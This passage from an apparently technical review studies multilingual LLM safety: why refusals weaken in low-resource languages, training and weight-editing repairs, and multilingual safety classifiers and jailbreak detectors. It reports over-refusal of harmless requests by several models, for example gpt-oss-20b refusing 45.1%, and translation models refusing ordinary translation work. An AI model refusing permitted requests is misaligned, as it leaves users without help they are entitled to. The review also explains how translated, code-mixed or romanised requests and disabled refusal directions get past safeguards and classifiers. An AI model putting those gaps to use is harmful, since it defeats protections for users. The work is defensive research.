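They explain the inaction by geometry. If refusal responds to harm along the English direction, a harm signal of length 1 at an angle θ to that direction contributes only cos θ, which is 0.64 at 50° but 0.05 at 87°. The measured angles between English and other languages' harm signals were 40 to 65° in Tier 1 and about 85 to 90° in Tier 4. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular, so the Tier 4 angles could come from either a real harm signal in a different direction or a classifier that had learned mostly noise.

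Another of their measurements counts against this explanation. If refusal fails because the harm signal is too weak to trigger it, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, the correlation between the two was positive in Qwen (0.53) but clearly negative in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68).

A weak signal can't fully explain the Tier 4 results, because the classifiers for Yoruba and Zulu fell almost to chance in the late layers of all three models, leaving no detectable signal there. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba, but only against everyday instructions, which are easier to tell apart from harmful prompts than the harmless twins in Minionese are. The Minionese result is also better evidence of a lost signal than the collapse Balani and Panda saw in Amharic, because its classifiers learned from each language directly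 rather than from English.

Even so, Google Translate may have blurred the few words in which the twins differ, before the model saw the prompt.

Romanised text could involve either failure. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that romanised text activates internal features largely separate from those for the native script and for English, so a harm signal learned in one script may not carry over to the other. In the health study, the models described the patient's symptoms correctly in their reasoning but still made less reliable decisions, which looks more like a failure to act. Splitting the text into more tokens is an unlikely cause, at least for Bangla, where Llama used about a third as many tokens per character for romanised text as for the native script.

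Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing languages makes harmful words less influential, an explanation that does not require disrupted routing. They ranked the words of each prompt by their influence on the answer and scored each word as 1 divided by its rank, so a word that ranks first in English and fourth in the mixed version falls from 1 to 0.25. When mixing languages turned a safe answer into a harmful one, the harmful words' scores had typically fallen. This is consistent with a weakened harm signal, but the lower scores could instead be a result of the model complying. The scores measure influence on the answer the model gave, and a refusal naturally depends more on the harmful words than a compliant answer does.

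Ifebi and colleagues also looked for directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in every language and found only one that transferred well. Even that one barely separated the two in Tier 4 languages. The researchers conclude that adjusting the refusal mechanism will not fix the problem in those languages, and that models must first get better at detecting harm.

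## Training models to refuse in many languages

If refusal training in English doesn't carry over to Bengali, a developer can translate the safety examples into Bengali and train on those too. This changes the model's parameters, so nothing extra has to run alongside the model, unlike with activation-based repairs such as the calibrated classifier of Aziz and colleagues. This training might also help where a model fails to recognise harm at all.

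The simplest way to train a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs each harmful request with a refusal and adjusts the model's parameters to make that refusal more likely. Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and teaches the model to favour the preferred answer.

### The costs of translated examples

Preference pairs written by native speakers are scarce in most languages, so developers usually translate English ones. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, warn that translations, especially into low-resource languages, often contain odd phrasing and errors, and that preference training is sensitive to such noise. Filtering the translations helps; Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

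Another obstacle is that translation models can refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, mostly avoided this by translating each sentence without its harmful words, then adding equivalents in the target language. They also added harmless words to the same sentence to produce a matching request that a model should answer. From 2,500 English requests, they made about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

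Copying the answers of a safer model is another way to get training data, but it can make a model less safe. In one experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues review, it raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous. Removing those answers reduced the damage.

Too much refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests in the new language or lose some of its general ability.

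### The reward gap

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, tries to make training less dependent on the quality of the translations. Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the one that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, start by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

RG = (1/|y_s|) log π(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) log π(y_u | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, y_s is the safe answer, y_u is the unsafe one, and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. If a model gives every token of a refusal a probability of 0.5 and every token of a harmful answer 0.1, the reward gap is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.61.

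Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Without this division, training made Llama 3.1 8B less safe than before.

The average gap for Llama was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali, where the tokens of the safe answer were about 4% more probable than those of the unsafe one. In a sample of 100 requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 9% of the time in English and 55% in Bengali. Languages with a larger gap usually had a lower attack success rate, but Qwen2.5 7B had both a larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali (0.20 against 0.14) and a much higher attack success rate (98% against 69%).

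### How MPO trains a model

MPO takes the gap in the model's dominant language, usually English, as the target for the other languages. The model has had the most safety training in that language, and the researchers can measure the gap there on original text instead of translations. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

L₁ = E[(β·RGᵗ − RGᵈ)²]

L₂ = E[‖hᵈ − hᵈ_ref‖²]

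L = L₁ + L₂

E is the average over the training examples. RGᵗ is the gap in the target language, which changes during training. RGᵈ is the gap in the dominant language, computed once from a frozen copy of the original model. The constant β was 1.0 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. L₁ is zero when RGᵗ equals RGᵈ/β, so with a β of 1.5, training moves the target-language gap toward two-thirds of the English gap.

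L₂ keeps the model's English behaviour from drifting by penalising any difference between the model's activations for the last token of each English prompt (hᵈ) and those of the frozen copy (hᵈ_ref).

For a Bengali example with a gap of 0.04 and an English target of 1.58, L₁ is (0.04 − 1.58)² ≈ 2.37. Training makes the safe answer more probable and the unsafe one less probable, and this effect weakens as the gap approaches 1.58. If the gap exceeds 1.58, the squared loss rises again and training narrows the gap. (According to the paper's appendix, training would preserve or even enlarge it, which is incorrect.) Direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method, has no such target and keeps rewarding a wider gap.

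### Results against standard preference training

For each of 100 English requests, the researchers paired the model's own refusal with a harmful answer from an existing dataset. They translated everything into six other languages with Google Translate, which gave 700 pairs, and trained each model on these pairs with MPO and with nine other methods. They counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so their attack success rates include some cases where the model misunderstood the request.

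| Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| ORPO, the best rival | 9.5% | 18.7% | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

DPO more than halved the average rate but barely changed the rate in Swahili, where MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. General ability stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama's score fell from 7.31 to 7.25 in English and rose from 4.81 to 4.92 in the other languages.

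Gemma 2 9B started out safer and improved less, from 11.0% to 6.8%. Qwen2.5 7B went from 37.6% to only 30.3%, and its rate in Swahili stayed above 92%. Safety training can't do much in a language that the model handles poorly. Qwen's MT-Bench score in Swahili was 2.4 before training, and Zhao and colleagues found that it often produced output unrelated to the prompt.

The English gap between safe and unsafe answers seems to be a useful target mainly because of its size. When the researchers replaced each example's English gap with the English average of 1.58, the attack success rate was 5.1%, slightly better than MPO's 6.0%, and the average MT-Bench score was 5.17 instead of 5.25. They still conclude that matching each example separately is better, but the evidence for this is weak. A fixed target of 2.0 cut the attack success rate to 2.1% but lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.47. Using the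 Swahili gap as the target made Llama less safe than no training did, with an attack success rate of 44.5%.

### Twelve European languages

The researchers tested MPO only on languages included in its training. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) asked whether training in one language would be enough. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. They call the last six low-resource, though most would be medium- or high-resource by their share of Common Crawl.

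The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama in which other people had disabled refusals by removing the refusal direction. Starting with models that don't refuse makes the effect of new training easier to see. They then trained the models using DPO on different mixtures of languages, with 2,889 preference pairs per language.

| Attack success rate | Llama 8B, last six languages | Llama 8B, all twelve | Llama 70B, last six languages | Llama 70B, all twelve |
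|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5% | 10.3% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Refusals disabled | 59.0% | 59.4% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| Trained in English only | 3.3% | 2.5% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained in the first six languages | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Trained in all but English | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Trained in all twelve | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

After English-only training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. After training in all twelve languages, the rates were 1.5% and 0.7%. The twelve-language training set also contained twelve times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding languages.

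Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the full mixture gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their table it gave the 8B model the highest rate of the four mixtures. English-only training gave the 8B model a lower rate, but the model also answered in the user's language less often. The share of answers in that language, which the researchers call language consistency, fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept answering in the right language under every mixture.

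Attack success rates do not show whether a model refuses in the wrong language, because such a refusal still prevents harm. Among the other models the researchers tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest, with rates of at most 2%, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

If a developer can train in only one language, the choice of language matters. The 8B model's average rate across the twelve languages was 2.5% after training in English and 3.5% after French, but 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. Safety training also transferred more easily between closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Polish and Czech.

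Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, if at all, in every language and under every mixture. Multiple-choice questions don't test writing, however. On 50 short writing tasks per language, the 8B model lost more fluency and correctness in the last six languages than in the first six. In the last six, it did better when a separate model translated the task into English and the answer back. The 70B model mostly became more fluent but less correct.

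### Training only the shared pathways

Refusal training normally adjusts parameters throughout a model, including many unrelated to refusal. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parameters that matter for refusal and train only those.

The researchers first scored neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers, by how much they contributed to refusing harmful requests, and discarded those that were also important for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first also changed the second. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. Each language has its own pathways, a small part of which overlaps with the English ones.

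To test whether the overlap matters, the researchers replaced its activations with values typical of harmless requests. The attack success rate against Qwen3-8B for AdvBench requests translated into other languages rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Interfering with random pathways changed almost nothing. Oddly, interfering with the full set of safety pathways, which includes the overlap, raised the rate only to 82.7%. The overlap affects refusal, but the method may also disturb other things.

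The researchers then fine-tuned three models on translated harmful requests and refusals, changing only the parameters in the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model. They explain how this could help another language with an approximation for a small training step:

ΔL_other ≈ −η(⟨g_other, g_English⟩ + α‖g_other‖²)

L_other is the safety loss in the other language, and η is the step size. Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how changes to the shared parameters would affect the loss in that language. The first term in the brackets measures how far the changes that reduce the loss in one language would also reduce it in the other. It can be large, zero or negative. The second term comes from training directly on the other language, with weight α, and is never negative.

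English-only training sets α to zero, so everything depends on the agreement between the languages. It worked much better for Gemma than for Qwen.

| Attack success rate | Trained in English only | Trained in English and other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, translated AdvBench | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, translated AdvBench | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 23.39% | 8.29% |

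It is unclear whether English-only training improved Qwen's result on MultiJail. The paper gives the untrained model's rate as 15.17% in one place and 28.11% in another, so the 23.39% rate after English-only training could be a clear deterioration or a small improvement. The two figures for the untrained model supposedly cover different sets of languages, yet the rate after full training is 8.29% in both places.

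The evidence for singling out pathways also comes largely from Qwen. On MultiJail, LoRA, a common low-compute method that trains small matrices added to the model, did as well as pathway training with Gemma (2.54% for both) and nearly as well with Llama 3.1 8B (5.94% against 4.97%). The difference was large only with Qwen, at 24.90% for LoRA and 8.29% for pathway training.

Miao and colleagues also report lower rates than MPO's, for example 4.58% against 6.22% for Llama on MultiJail. But their MPO figures for individual languages match, to the second decimal place, those that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, so Miao's team probably copied them. If so, differences in training data and grading could account for part of the gap.

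### Editing weights without training

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, skip training altogether and calculate the change in the model's weights directly. They record how a small set of safety neurons responds to harmful requests in English and in another language. The calculation then looks for a change ΔW to the weights of those neurons that makes

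‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

as small as possible. X_low holds the inputs that harmful requests in the other language send to the neurons, and D is the difference between the English response and the current one. The first term therefore pulls the other language's response towards the English one. The second discourages any effect on harmless requests (X_safe), and the third keeps the change small. An exact formula gives the answer in a single calculation, as in ordinary linear regression.

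The researchers tested seven small models on 313 harmful requests in each language and counted the unsafe answers.

| Unsafe answers out of 313 | Unedited | Weight editing | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

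Averaged across languages, editing did better than MPO on both Llama models but worse on all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the lowest average on every model, so editing is more useful as a supplement to MPO than as a replacement for it. Editing also made results for Hebrew slightly worse on both Llama models.

Liang and colleagues' claim that low-resource languages gained the most is true only of the number of unsafe answers removed, not the proportion. In Qwen2.5 7B, editing eliminated 81% of the unsafe answers in English and 39% of those in Bengali. The model gave six times as many unsafe answers in Bengali as in English before the edit, and 20 times as many afterwards.

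The calculation is quick, but it depends on well-chosen reference prompts. When the researchers used only one of their two sets, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 28.3% in the unedited model to 68.6%, and the model's score on a maths test fell from 18.6% to 0.1%.

### Languages outside the training data

No developer can collect safety data in every language, so it matters whether training also helps in languages left out of it. Miao and colleagues tested this by leaving Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of training one at a time. The average attack success rate in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. However, they tested this on Gemma, which had also responded well to English-only training, and Qwen might not have done as well.

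The other methods offer less evidence. Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot" because the edit did not use the test prompts, but it did use other prompts in the target languages. The single-language experiments with RefusEU do cover unseen languages, and the results depend on the model and the language of the training data. None of these experiments includes a language as poorly represented as Yoruba or Zulu, where even detecting harm is difficult.

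### Refusing too much

Most of these studies provide little evidence about over-refusal. RefusEU contains only harmful requests, so its safety test can't detect the problem. The scores for knowledge and writing make it unlikely that the trained models refuse everything, but they would not reveal a model that had started refusing harmless questions about medicines or locks.

Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal using the harmless prompts in XSTest that sound harmful. After pathway training, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest is in English, so it can't detect over-refusal in the languages the training was meant to protect.

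The problem can be large in recent open-weight models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested several of them in 44 languages, using translated harmful requests and harmless requests with nearly the same wording.

| Model | Translated harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.7% | 6.1% |
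| Apertus 8B | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.8% | 29.6% |

The second version of Apertus, a Swiss model, was much safer than the first but more than twice as likely to refuse a harmless request. The refusal figures are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since every model received requests from the same collection.

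However, a model can answer few harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. On a second collection, Qwen3.5 answered 0.4% of the translated harmful requests and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests may help, because a model can't tell them apart by their general wording. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal.

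### Data and computing costs

These methods need relatively little computing power. MPO used 700 preference pairs, pathway training changes less than 1% of the parameters, and weight editing requires no training run. But finding the pathways or safety neurons takes extra work for each model and language, and changing fewer parameters does not reduce the need for translated prompts.

Good answers are harder to obtain than prompts, and some methods do without them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses only the prompts from XSafety and no outside answers. But professional translators had already checked those prompts, so the method still depends on human work that hasn't been done for most languages.

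### Losing safety and gaining it

Harmful training seems to carry over between languages more easily than safety training does. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that harmful training in one language made two open-weight models less safe in every language tested, while their general knowledge stayed intact. By contrast, safety training in English left Llama 70B with weak protection in Slovenian and Qwen3 with weak protection on MultiJail.

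A single refusal mechanism shared by many languages would better explain this difference. Damaging it would stop refusals in all of those languages, but repairing it would help only in those where the model detects the harm and that signal reaches the mechanism. The formula for a small training step doesn't explain the difference, because if a step that improves safety in English also helps Slovenian, the opposite step should harm Slovenian by about the same amount.

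RefusEU fits this explanation. Removing the refusal direction had damaged the mechanism that the languages share, so a repair in one language should spread to the others. English-only training did cut the 70B model's attack success rate in the last six languages from 68.7% to 9.1%. The asymmetry is therefore a tendency that depends on which part of the process has failed.

The loss of safety can also be uneven across languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on harmless examples in nine languages. Some models became more willing to answer harmful requests and others less willing, depending on the training and test languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English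 generally fell after training in other languages.

This kind of damage can happen without an attacker. A company that adapts a model to Portuguese customer service could accidentally weaken its refusals, then see an apparent improvement when it tests the model's safety in English. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that English safety tests alone are inadequate. Their results suggest that developers should repeat safety tests in each language they serve whenever they fine-tune a model, even on harmless data.

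## Screening prompts and answers across languages

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add safety classifiers, with an input classifier to screen prompts and an output classifier to screen answers. The operator can retrain or replace either one without changing the model. But a classifier still has to recognise harm in the language of the request, and it is often worse at this than the model it protects.

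### When the model knows a language and the classifier doesn't

Operators run a classifier on every message, so it has to be fast and cheap. Most open classifiers have between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot, and a small model has less capacity to learn many languages.

A classifier can also fail in a language it processes well. Developers train it to recognize harm using labelled examples, and if those are all in English, it may not recognize the same harm in another language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open-weight input classifier from Astroware AI, attributes this gap to the lack of labelled examples in other languages.

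In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector of jailbreak prompts on English examples, then tested it in English and ten other languages. It caught 10.6% of the jailbreak prompts, or about 35 of 330. Since 30 of the 330 were in English, it may have caught hardly any of the translations. It raised only about one false alarm, so an operator who relied on complaints from ordinary users would not have noticed the problem.

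### Accuracy by language

Studies of classifiers usually report an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score alone doesn't show whether a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. A classifier that flags half of the harmful prompts and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, usually written as 67. A classifier that flags everything also scores 67 if half of the test prompts are harmful.

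The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares classifiers on RTP-LX, a collection of prompts for testing toxicity detection in about 40 languages.

| F1 on RTP-LX prompts | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 52.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
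| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard and NemoGuard work very well in English but are nearly useless in Arabic. PolyGuard, trained in 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode lose much less performance. Llama Guard 3 is about equally poor in every language, perhaps because its definition of harm differs from the test's.

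The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same classifier. It labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and only the strict mode counts "controversial" as harmful. Switching to the loose mode lowers the score by 17 points in English but by 40 points in the 30 other languages. Outside English, the classifier apparently still detects a problem but often labels it only "controversial". This resembles the threshold shift inside models that answer translated requests. An operator who chose the loose mode based on English tests would lose far more protection in other languages than those tests suggest.

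The language gap is smaller for answers than for prompts, at least in widely used languages. On PolyGuard's collection of answers in 17 such languages, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 79.3 in English and between 76.0 and 79.0 in the eight other languages with separate results. WildGuard's score again fell sharply, from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic.

These averages are a poor guide to performance in the languages with the least data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages and safety policies, found that every family of classifiers did best when everything was in English. Two of the models scored above 97 in that setting, which the paper calls a deceptive ceiling because those scores did not carry over to low-resource languages.

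### Training on translated examples

The obvious fix is to translate the labelled examples. Qwen3Guard's developers used Qwen's own translation model to translate material into 15 more languages, as part of a dataset of 1.19 million examples. They checked the results with software that detects mixed languages, a language model as judge, and manual review of a sample. Chinese and English still make up almost half of the data, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up 5.6%. The developers list 119 supported languages and dialects, so in most of them the classifier depends on what it learned from other languages.

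HaloGuard's developers started with written rules, an idea they took from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In that closed system, a language model writes training examples based on a "constitution", a plain-language description of what is forbidden and what is allowed. For each harmful topic, HaloGuard's developers also generated harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, such as a historian's or a lawyer's question, so that the classifier could not rely on alarming words.

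In an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. A test made up only of harmful prompts would have missed this error and given the classifier a perfect score. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too, into 46 languages.

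The final mixture may still contain a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. In the report's breakdown, 45.4% of the English examples are harmful, compared with 25.4% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 26.7% of those in the European group, although the report describes the balance within each language as roughly one to one. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn that a prompt in Japanese is less likely to be harmful than one in English.

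Some of the imbalance arises because translation models refuse to translate harmful examples. These refusals typically remove between 5% and 20% of the harmful examples in a language, and more in low-resource languages. Some refusals were also included in the data as if they were translations; the first one the developers noticed was in Swahili. They now compare each translation with 16 standard refusals and discard it if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the two are easy to separate.

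Checking whether a translation had kept the original's harmful intent was harder. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which are also the languages where bad translations are most likely.

Translated examples also leave out harms and expressions that have no English original. Lemofouet and colleagues review two projects whose results support using local material. CultureGuard built 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages, with checks by native speakers, and the resulting classifier beat ones trained on translated English data. Naively translated data reduced the performance of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore's mixture of English and local languages.

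### Thirteen languages for a hundred

Labelled examples aren't available in every language, so *CREST* tried to cover 100 languages by training in 13. It started with XLM-R, a small model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and used that model's activations to decide which languages could stand in for others.

The developers first translated the MultiJail requests into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R. They averaged the activations over all the requests to get one point for each language, then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the points into eight groups. They picked one or two languages from each group, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them, and trained XLM-R to tell safe texts from unsafe ones. They call all 13 languages high-resource, although that label is questionable for Swahili.

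The larger version, with 560 million parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English across six test sets. In 11 languages outside the training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala, the averages ranged from 82.6 to 86.3. These averages combine two kinds of test with different results, so the small gap between English and the other languages does not by itself show nearly complete transfer. Three of the sets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful prompts, and a classifier can raise its score on those by flagging more prompts.

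| Larger CREST model, mean F1 | English | 11 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets with only harmful prompts | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| Three sets that include harmless texts | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 |

The larger CREST model caught about as much harmful content in the unseen languages as in English, so its lower scores on the other sets probably come from false alarms. The problem is worse in the smaller model. On JBB-Behaviors, where half of the prompts are harmful, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 66.7. The smaller model scored within a point of that in Icelandic, Sinhala, Pashto and Hausa, and only 62.4 in Thai.

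CREST also misses many harmful requests in English. Every prompt in HarmBench is harmful, so precision is always 1 and recall can be calculated from F1. The larger CREST model's F1 score of 86.9 means that it caught 77% of the English requests. The larger version of PolyGuard caught 99%.

The evidence for choosing languages by cluster is mixed. A version trained only in Hindi scored 86.3 on six Indian languages, compared with 82.7 for one trained only in Chinese. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, however, the Chinese version led by less than a point (85.8 to 85.1). In both groups, training on both languages produced higher scores than training on either alone. Comparing the 13 chosen languages with 13 random ones would be a more direct test.

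Training in a related language worked about as well as training in the target language. The Hindi version scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, while versions trained in those languages scored 84.7 and 85.6. Training in a low-resource language gave worse results overall. The Sindhi version averaged 78.0 across 15 Indian languages, compared with 85.6 for the Hindi version.

Almost all of these scores come from machine-translated tests, and machine translation also produced the non-English training data. The classifier may therefore do better on translated prompts than on what people actually write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set of culturally sensitive material, the larger CREST model scored only 56.8. DuoGuard, a classifier of similar size that CREST beat easily on the English tests, scored 76.6.

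### A detector that pulls jailbreak prompts together

Jiang and colleagues also gave their detector translated examples. They argue that jailbreak prompts form a separate cluster for each language in the activation space of existing detectors, so a boundary learned in one language doesn't fit another. Their method therefore also pulls these clusters together.

The researchers started with 270 jailbreak prompts and 270 harmless ones in English. A language model translated each prompt three times into each of ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili, and then back into English. The researchers discarded translations whose meaning had changed. A translated jailbreak prompt also had to elicit a harmful answer from a model, and a translated harmless prompt had to produce much the same answer as the original. They kept at most one translation per prompt and language, which left about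 73% of the possible translations for the harmless prompts but only 36% for the jailbreak prompts.

The detector turns each prompt into a list of 128 numbers, z, scaled to length 1, so multiplying two lists gives their cosine similarity. For each prompt i in a training batch, a contrastive loss measures how well its neighbours match it:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(zᵢ·z_a / τ)]

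Here p runs over P(i), the other prompts with the same label, a runs over the other prompts in the batch, and τ is 0.1. Suppose a Tamil jailbreak prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to a Swahili jailbreak prompt and 0.9 to a harmless Tamil one. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁹) ≈ 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the similarity to the harmless prompt to 0.6, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The researchers combine this loss with an ordinary classification loss that gives more weight to the jailbreak examples, which are scarcer.

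P(i) includes every prompt with the same label, so the method pulls all jailbreak prompts together, whatever they ask for, even though the paper presents this as learning a prompt's intention. Matching each prompt only with its own translations gave 100% recall but noticeably lower precision.

| Training of the detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 97.2 | 10.6 | 19.1 |
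| Unfiltered translations | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| Filtered translations, ordinary training | 96.7 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Full method, average of five runs | 98.0 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| Full method, published result | 99.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from training on translated examples. The published score is the best of five runs, and the average run beats ordinary training on the same data by only half a point. The test score also peaked at 98.5 after the eleventh pass through the training data and fell to 91.1 after the thirteenth, so the published score depends partly on when it was measured.

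The detector also did well when tested on each language after training without it, with an average F1 of 97.1 and a low of 87.7 in Burmese. But the test consists of 60 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and their translations, so missing one jailbreak lowers recall in a language by 3.3 points.

It is also unclear whether the detector recognizes harmful requests or only the jailbreak templates that contain them. The test items average 1,526 tokens, which suggests that many are long templates, whose length and layout can survive translation. The detector reads only the first 512 tokens, so it could miss a harmful request that comes later. The experiment doesn't show that the detector would catch a harmful request translated into Bengali without a template.

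Its clearest advantage is speed. It processed 38 prompts per second on two graphics cards, while a small GPT-4o model asked to label the same prompts processed 0.8 per second. GPT-5, with no special training, had an F1 of 95.5 but processed only one prompt every 14 seconds.

### Translating everything into English first

An operator with a good English classifier could translate each prompt into English, screen the translation and, if it passes, send the original prompt to the model. The operator can then translate and screen the model's answer in the same way before showing the user the untranslated answer. The classifier needs no labelled examples in other languages, and the operator can improve the translator and the classifier separately.

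*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested ways of detecting toxic comments in 17 languages. It compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when one had.

Choosing the best combination after seeing the results favours translation, because it had more combinations to choose from. When both approaches used the same fixed classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the advantage is probably real. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the study as showing a consistent benefit in most low-resource languages, but the benefit was greater in better-resourced ones, where translations are more accurate. The method therefore helps least in low-resource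 languages, where classifiers are weakest.

Toxic comments also differ from harmful requests. An insult often remains recognisable in a rough translation, but a request can become harmless if the translator gets one verb wrong. The classifier would then approve the translation, and the model would answer the original. Liang and colleagues call this loss of intent a fundamental weakness of translation-based methods.

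If the model understands Hausa better than the translator does, some harmful requests will be mistranslated as harmless and get past the classifier, but the model will still understand the originals. One remedy is to give the model the translation instead, so that it reads the same text as the classifier. A request that lost its harmful meaning would then do no damage, but ordinary users would get worse answers whenever the translator made a mistake.

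The Meta study found that language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic text, which left the classifier with no translation to check. Further training on translation stopped the refusals in the samples that human annotators checked, but it could make toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages. An operator could treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign, though this would block some harmless messages.

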